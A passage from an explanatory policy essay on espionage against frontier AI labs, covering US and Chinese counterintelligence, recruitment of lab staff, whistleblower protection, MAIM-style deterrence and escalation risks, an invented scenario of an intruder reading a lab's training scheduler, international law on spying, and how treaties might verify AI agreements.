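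Defense One reported in September 2025 that the government was expected to cut the NCSC, which tracks foreign efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. Marcus reported in *‘Patel needs to wake up’* that the FBI, which investigates suspected spies, had reassigned about a quarter of its agents to immigration cases. A letter from the office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, cited reports that experts on hostile countries were among those rotated onto this work. A disputed account from October 2026 described FBI squads with only 50 to 60% of their posts filled.

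Former agents and opposition politicians may have reasons to stress the damage, and none of these accounts identifies a spy at an AI lab whom the FBI missed. The effects could also take years to appear, because espionage investigations can be slow, as the one into the CIA's losses in China was.

### State control in China

China revised its counterespionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", even if they are not formally state secrets. A lab's training schedule could plausibly qualify. The authorities can also stop citizens from leaving the country if they think the departure might endanger national security.

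The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain an executive as leverage. Anyone who still went was to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows that such limits apply to all Chinese AI staff.

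Travel limits give foreign intelligence services fewer chances to meet researchers at conferences. They don't stop intruders from getting into a company's network, and confiscating a researcher's passport may give that person a grievance.

The broad law also discourages conversations that would be ordinary business elsewhere. In May 2023 state security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that pays specialists to answer clients' questions. An engineer at a Chinese server company now has good reason to refuse such work, which makes it harder for spies to find unwitting sources but also keeps information from foreign investors and honest researchers. The NCSC warned in 2023 that the law could put foreign companies, academics and journalists at legal risk.

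### Which side can find human sources more easily

China probably has more opportunities to recruit sources at American labs than the United States has at Chinese ones. American labs hire from all over the world, and their staff move between companies, socialise with competitors and travel freely. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad. China can put pressure on some of them through relatives in China, which a foreign intelligence service can rarely do to an engineer whose whole family lives in Hangzhou.

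A person under such pressure should be seen as a possible victim rather than a suspect. Suppose a lab has 600 employees born in a rival country and two of them are spies. Distrusting all 600 would mean wrongly distrusting 598. Screening by birthplace would also have missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Soviet sources at Los Alamos who were born in New York. It makes more sense for a lab to look at who has access to the training schedule and to offer confidential help to anyone under pressure.

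American intelligence has advantages too. DeepSeek publishes detailed technical papers, Chinese insiders talk to the press, and job advertisements revealed DeepSeek's planned data center. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad rely on foreign providers whom Beijing cannot easily control. In May 2025 the CIA released videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact, though the videos don't indicate how many do.

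All of this describes opportunities to recruit sources, and nobody outside the two governments knows how many sources either has. One well-placed agent in a tightly controlled Chinese lab could provide more useful information than 20 people passing on gossip in San Francisco.

### What secrecy costs

Security measures take time and computing away from research. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that normal monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions to contain an intrusion. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping heron-7 for one day to look for an intruder would lose $960,000 worth of computing time. RAND warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

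Suspicion of researchers can drive them out of a country as well as cause delays. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also brought cases against university scientists, several of which collapsed. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. About 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey was not a random sample, and many who consider leaving may stay. But if a researcher does move to a rival country, that country gains years of knowledge without having to recruit a spy.

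Secrecy can also hide problems the public has a legitimate interest in knowing about. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the American government. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is punishing someone for leaking or for complaining.

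California passed a law in 2025 that protects employees of frontier AI developers when they report serious dangers to the authorities. Outside testers can also find problems. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations.

A lab can protect its schedule without silencing whistleblowers. An employee who thinks heron-7 is dangerous needs to describe what the model did and which warnings managers ignored, and a regulator can usually assess that without knowing that the model is in South's second hall. If the location matters, for example because the building is unsafe, the employee can give it to the regulator in confidence. A rule that forbids staff from discussing the run with anyone outside the company would deter whistleblowers more than a spy's source, who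 is already prepared to break the rules.

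## Whether spying on AI projects makes attacks more or less likely

A government that spies on a rival's AI project might be reassured by what it learns, or it might find a reason to attack. The better a lab hides its training runs, the less a rival government knows about the threat they pose. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the most widely discussed proposal for deterrence between AI powers, relies on governments watching one another well enough to tell a threatening project from an ordinary one.

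### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the possibility that one state will build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) before its rivals. That state might use it to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage such a project, racing for dominance should look pointless.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But a government applying MAIM threatens to stop its rival in advance, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. It depends more on intelligence because it has to judge what the rival is about to achieve.

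MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states should deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs would design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

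### Why spying might steady a rivalry

The argument that spying makes attacks less likely needs five premises:

1. Each state can get access to its rival's projects.
2. The access shows which project is dangerous.
3. It does so early enough for the government to respond.
4. It lasts long enough to guide the response.
5. The rival tolerates the spying, or at least does not mistake it for the start of an attack.

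The Cold War offers some evidence that spying can ease fears about a rival's lead. In the late 1950s, many American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. After the first spy satellites photographed Soviet territory, American analysts estimated in September 1961 that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the fear faded.

Human sources had more mixed effects. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began telling its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on at night in Britain's defence ministry. Because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, officers in London sent ones they did not believe, which fed Soviet leaders' false fear of an attack. One of those officers, Oleg Gordievsky, was secretly working for Britain, and he helped to correct that fear by revealing how frightened Soviet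 leaders were. Historians disagree about how close those leaders came to acting on their fear during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises four objections to the argument as it applies to AI: governments would watch poor proxies for progress, progress could be too fast for them, development is too dispersed to follow, and espionage can itself cause escalation.

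### Access and the dangerous project

The premise that spies can get into AI labs is the easiest to accept, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most labs and argue that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on a rival's AI work. However, Arnold thinks Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. If so, China could confirm that most American projects were ordinary, while the United States might fear Chinese projects it could not see.

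Recognising the dangerous project is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise chips, computing power and data centers. Arnold would also track new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, reportedly needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

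Even a source inside the lab could not report what the lab does not know. For example, Abecassis points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities.

Autonomous research may also arrive too gradually to give a clear signal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the important role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of autonomous research. An agency could correctly report every month that AIs were doing slightly more of a lab's research, but its government might never find that a single month's change justified an attack.

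Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, while a government would have to detect a rival's recursion before it could respond.

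Dispersed development adds to the difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree. If a dangerous project is equally likely to be at any of 12 labs and an agency can see into nine, there is a 25% chance that the project is at one of the other three. Reassuring reports from the nine might not calm a government that fears for its survival.

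### False alarms and missed warnings

In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In the example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

An agency that lowers its standard of proof will miss fewer dangerous projects but raise more false alarms. The next table uses invented error rates for an agency that assesses 200 large projects over ten years. Only one of the projects is a bid for dominance.

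| Evidence | Chance of flagging the dangerous project | Chance of flagging an ordinary project | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation, with a strict standard of proof | 50% | 5% | About 10 |
| Outside observation, with a loose standard of proof | 90% | 20% | About 40 |
| Good sources inside the labs | 90% | 1% | About 2 |

Good inside sources reduce both kinds of error, which is the main reason to expect spying to prevent attacks. But dangerous projects are so rare in this example that even the best-informed agency raises about two false alarms for each dangerous project it finds. If the government attacked every project the agency flagged, most of its attacks would be mistakes.

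How sure a government wants to be before it attacks depends on which mistake it fears more. Let p be the chance that a project is dangerous, M the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone, and F the harm from attacking an ordinary one. If the government wants only to minimise expected harm, and an attack would certainly work, it should attack when:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If M is 19 times as large as F, the threshold falls to 5%, and 19 out of 20 attacks made at exactly 5% confidence would hit ordinary projects. A government that believes it would not survive a rival's success may therefore attack on weak evidence. However, attacking a nuclear power could itself start a catastrophic war, which would make F enormous too. If the attack would only delay the project, the threshold is higher still.

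Arnold describes how such fears could reinforce themselves. A government might attack because it thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence and is about to attack first. Even perfect knowledge of the rival's training runs would not remove this fear, because the government would also need to know what the rival believed about the government's own runs.

A false intelligence report can bring a country close to armed action before anyone stops it. Torres (2026), in *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, quotes a CNN story about an "entirely false" American intelligence report that AI had partly generated. The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and armed Americans were preparing to board it. Torres's title is an exaggeration, because boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war.

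### Whether the warning arrives in time

Governments might have very little time to act on a correct warning. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years.

In the earlier example of a 100-day run, a source's report took 15 days to reach the agency, and analysts needed another 30 to corroborate it. If the source learned of a recursion on its first day and the recursion took six months, the government would have about 135 days left after corroboration. If the recursion took three weeks, the government would have six days to act on an uncorroborated report, and corroboration would come more than three weeks after the recursion ended.

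Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than through a sudden leap or with a single moment of danger. Gradual progress would give agencies time to check their reports, but states relying on MAIM would have no obvious point at which to threaten an attack.

On MAIM's escalation ladder, even minor sabotage could make a government lose the access it needs to decide whether to escalate further. But some sabotage might go on for a long time without leading to war. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects slowed but neither stopped. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited, and players in an exercise do not face the public anger or military pressure that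 real leaders would.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, applies the idea to computer intrusions. A state that might want to attack a network during a crisis usually has to break in long beforehand, but a state that only wants warning of threats also has reason to break into its rivals' networks. A victim that finds an intruder cannot reliably tell which purpose the intruder has.

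An intruder reading an AI lab's job scheduler might want reassurance that a training run is harmless, but the same records could help a thief choose which model to steal or a saboteur choose which machines to disrupt. The intruder's government may not have decided how to use the access, and a later government could use it differently.

Victims can also be wrong about who the intruder is. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into several American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had mentored them.

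Arnold calls it an open question whether the United States and China would tolerate each other's spying. The Cold War superpowers tolerated some, but there were limits. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, a Paris summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. Spying on AI projects may be even harder to tolerate because the information a government gathers to monitor its rival could also help it catch up.

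American policy does not clearly separate tolerable from intolerable spying either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It proposes detailed classified rules for officials and a deliberately less specific public position. A foreign agency that reads a training schedule but copies no weights might not know whether the United States would tolerate it.

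### An intruder in the scheduler

Imagine that heron-7, the invented lab's large training job, has been running at South for two weeks when warships from the lab's country and a rival country collide. Both governments put forces on alert. Two days later, on 20 May, the lab's security staff find that someone has been using an engineer's account to read the scheduler every night since 3 May.

#### The rival's side

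The rival's intelligence agency had feared that heron-7 was the start of fully autonomous research. The records suggest that it is an ordinary reinforcement learning job, since engineers submit the changes by hand and other teams' experiments continue as usual. The agency has changed nothing on the lab's network and has told its leaders that heron-7 is no reason to attack.

#### The lab's side

The lab's government knows none of this. It knows that the intruder appeared the day before heron-7 started, and that the stolen account can cancel jobs as well as read about them. A saboteur would probably begin by finding out where the job was running, but so would a spy who only wanted to watch, so catching an intruder reading the scheduler is weak evidence of a planned attack. If officials thought that 90% of saboteurs and 60% of spies would read the scheduler, the discovery should raise a 10%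 suspicion of sabotage to only about 14%. But an official who recommends doing nothing will get the blame if heron-7 fails the following night.

| Response | What the lab's government wants | What the rival might think |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account quietly | To remove the risk without a public quarrel | The lab has something new to hide |
| Close the account and move heron-7 | To protect the run | The lab is using the crisis as cover for a dash towards superintelligence |
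| Leave the account open but remove its power to cancel jobs | To identify the intruder and let the rival see that the run is harmless | Nothing, unless it notices the change and suspects that the records are now false |
| Protest privately | To make the rival explain itself | The lab's government is preparing to retaliate |

If the lab closes the account and moves heron-7, the rival loses its best evidence that the job is harmless just when it most wants reassurance. The rival may also expect to lose any other access it has, and some of its officials will want to use that access for sabotage while they can. The two governments have made each other more suspicious even though both acted cautiously.

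The rival could explain that it was only reading, but a saboteur would say the same. The explanation would be more believable if the stolen account could never cancel jobs, although this would not rule out a second intruder elsewhere on the network. The lab's government could also offer to share a limited record of heron-7 while the crisis lasts. Such an arrangement would be much easier to agree on before a crisis.

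### Whether MAIM or the race creates the danger

Shortly after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objections, which Mazarr restates in a later essay, were that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack. They also feared that mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

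Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger because states would discuss their limits, escalate in steps and eventually accept inspections. The threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept transparency they would otherwise refuse.

Abecassis had already found this circular, because states would need transparency to know when to carry out the threat that was supposed to produce transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with what states can do alone, including espionage, and add verification later. This solves the problem only if early espionage is good enough to make the threat credible.

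Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would spy on one another and make mistakes even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a policy of preventive sabotage can make a mistake more harmful, because attack plans are ready and each side expects the other to use them. It is unclear whether talks and inspections would outweigh this effect, since no two states have tried the policy.

Espionage may also remove a reason to attack by letting a weaker state catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Tighter security at the leading labs makes theft harder, so it could increase the temptation to attack.

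Replies from 2026 rely less on threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, but also favors gathering as much intelligence as possible about Chinese AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI projects and society resilient enough that it has less to fear from a rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, worry that heavy protection of AI projects could look like an escalation and alarm a rival rather than calm it.

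*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the fear that the first state to get powerful AI would use it to destroy other countries' independence. Knowing about a training run would not remove this fear, because a copied schedule doesn't show how a government will use the finished model. A source close to that government's leaders might have some evidence of their intentions, but leaders can change their minds.

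Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would readily start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the main rivals both have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if there were clear evidence that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Espionage could provide that evidence.

The effect of spying depends partly on what a government already believes. Accurate intelligence should make a government less likely to attack if it wrongly fears an ordinary project, but could lead it to attack if it has underestimated a dangerous one. That attack would respond to a real danger, but it could still start a war.

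### Espionage in international law

No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, although almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but that the method used may be. An intrusion that damaged a lab's computers would be harder to defend legally than one that only copied a file.

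Scholars and governments disagree about whether copying data from computers in another state violates that state's sovereignty. The legal scholar Russell Buchan argues that taking confidential data does. France took a similar view in 2019, saying that a state's unauthorised entry into French systems may breach French sovereignty. In 2018, Britain's attorney general had rejected a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.

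The purpose of the spying can also matter. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. Reading a training schedule to look for a military threat would arguably not break that agreement, but the same schedule could help a competitor plan a product launch.

The law is clearer about attacks than about spying. Most international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and the UN Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war. They are proposing a change in norms, since current law does not treat training a model as an armed attack.

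### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies in an agreement

States could reduce their dependence on spying by agreeing to let others check their work. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement. Three use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three need the least preparation, while the technical methods still require substantial research.

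| Source | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Staff report violations privately; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation, unless staff lie well | States can act without the rival's permission, but outsiders struggle to check their findings |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Help to find chips and enforce research bans | Help to enforce research bans | Help to find chips; the United States and China also make their own checks |
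| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | First priority for finding covert projects | An official from the researcher's own country might supervise | Watch known high-risk organisations first, then search for unknown ones |

The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If a project needs 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If it needs only 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. It also falls to 26% if the project needs 300 people but each is ten times less likely to report it.

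Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests several ways to encourage whistleblowing. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards also attract people who invent claims, so an inspectorate would still have to check each one.

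Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. For declared labs, Scher would rely more on automated checks of code and chip use. Scher also expects AI to eventually do much or all of the research. A secret project might then need few human researchers, leaving fewer people to blow the whistle, answer an inspector's questions or become sources.

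A treaty would not necessarily end the threat of attack either. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and would allow the agreement's members to disrupt superintelligence development if needed. Abecassis likewise would draw the line earlier than MAIM does, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than a lab's research. Verification would give governments better evidence before they acted and let an accused state respond.

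### Could a treaty protect spies?

The American–Soviet treaties of 1972 introduced the arms-control rule against interfering with national technical means, and also barred each side from deliberately hiding weapons from the other's satellites. The rule protected only means used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Satellites met this condition because they stayed in space, but spy planes that entered another country's airspace without permission did not.

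Human sources would be very hard to include in an agreement not to interfere with spying. A government that promised not to interfere with foreign spies would have to stop arresting them, and no arms treaty has required that. In 1986, while one of the 1972 arms treaties was still in force, the Soviet Union executed Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer who had spied for the CIA. States could more plausibly promise not to punish employees who report violations to an agreed inspectorate. Those employees would be using a legal channel set up by the treaty rather than spying.

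A state that agreed to tolerate a rival's cyber intrusions would have no assurance that the intruder would only read data. Arms control suggests a safer approach. Missiles radio measurements to the ground during tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union could intercept each other's signals to check compliance. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which never entered into force, barred both sides from encrypting the signals when this would impede verification. The 1991 START I treaty also required each side to give the other recordings of the signals.

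AI labs could similarly provide a limited record of large jobs, kept on a separate system from the one that controls the chips, with each job's size, start date and declared purpose. Inspectors would need ways to detect false entries, and the lab would reveal some commercially useful information. But if a rival then broke into the lab's real scheduler, it could no longer claim that it had needed to do so just to find out whether a large run was under way.
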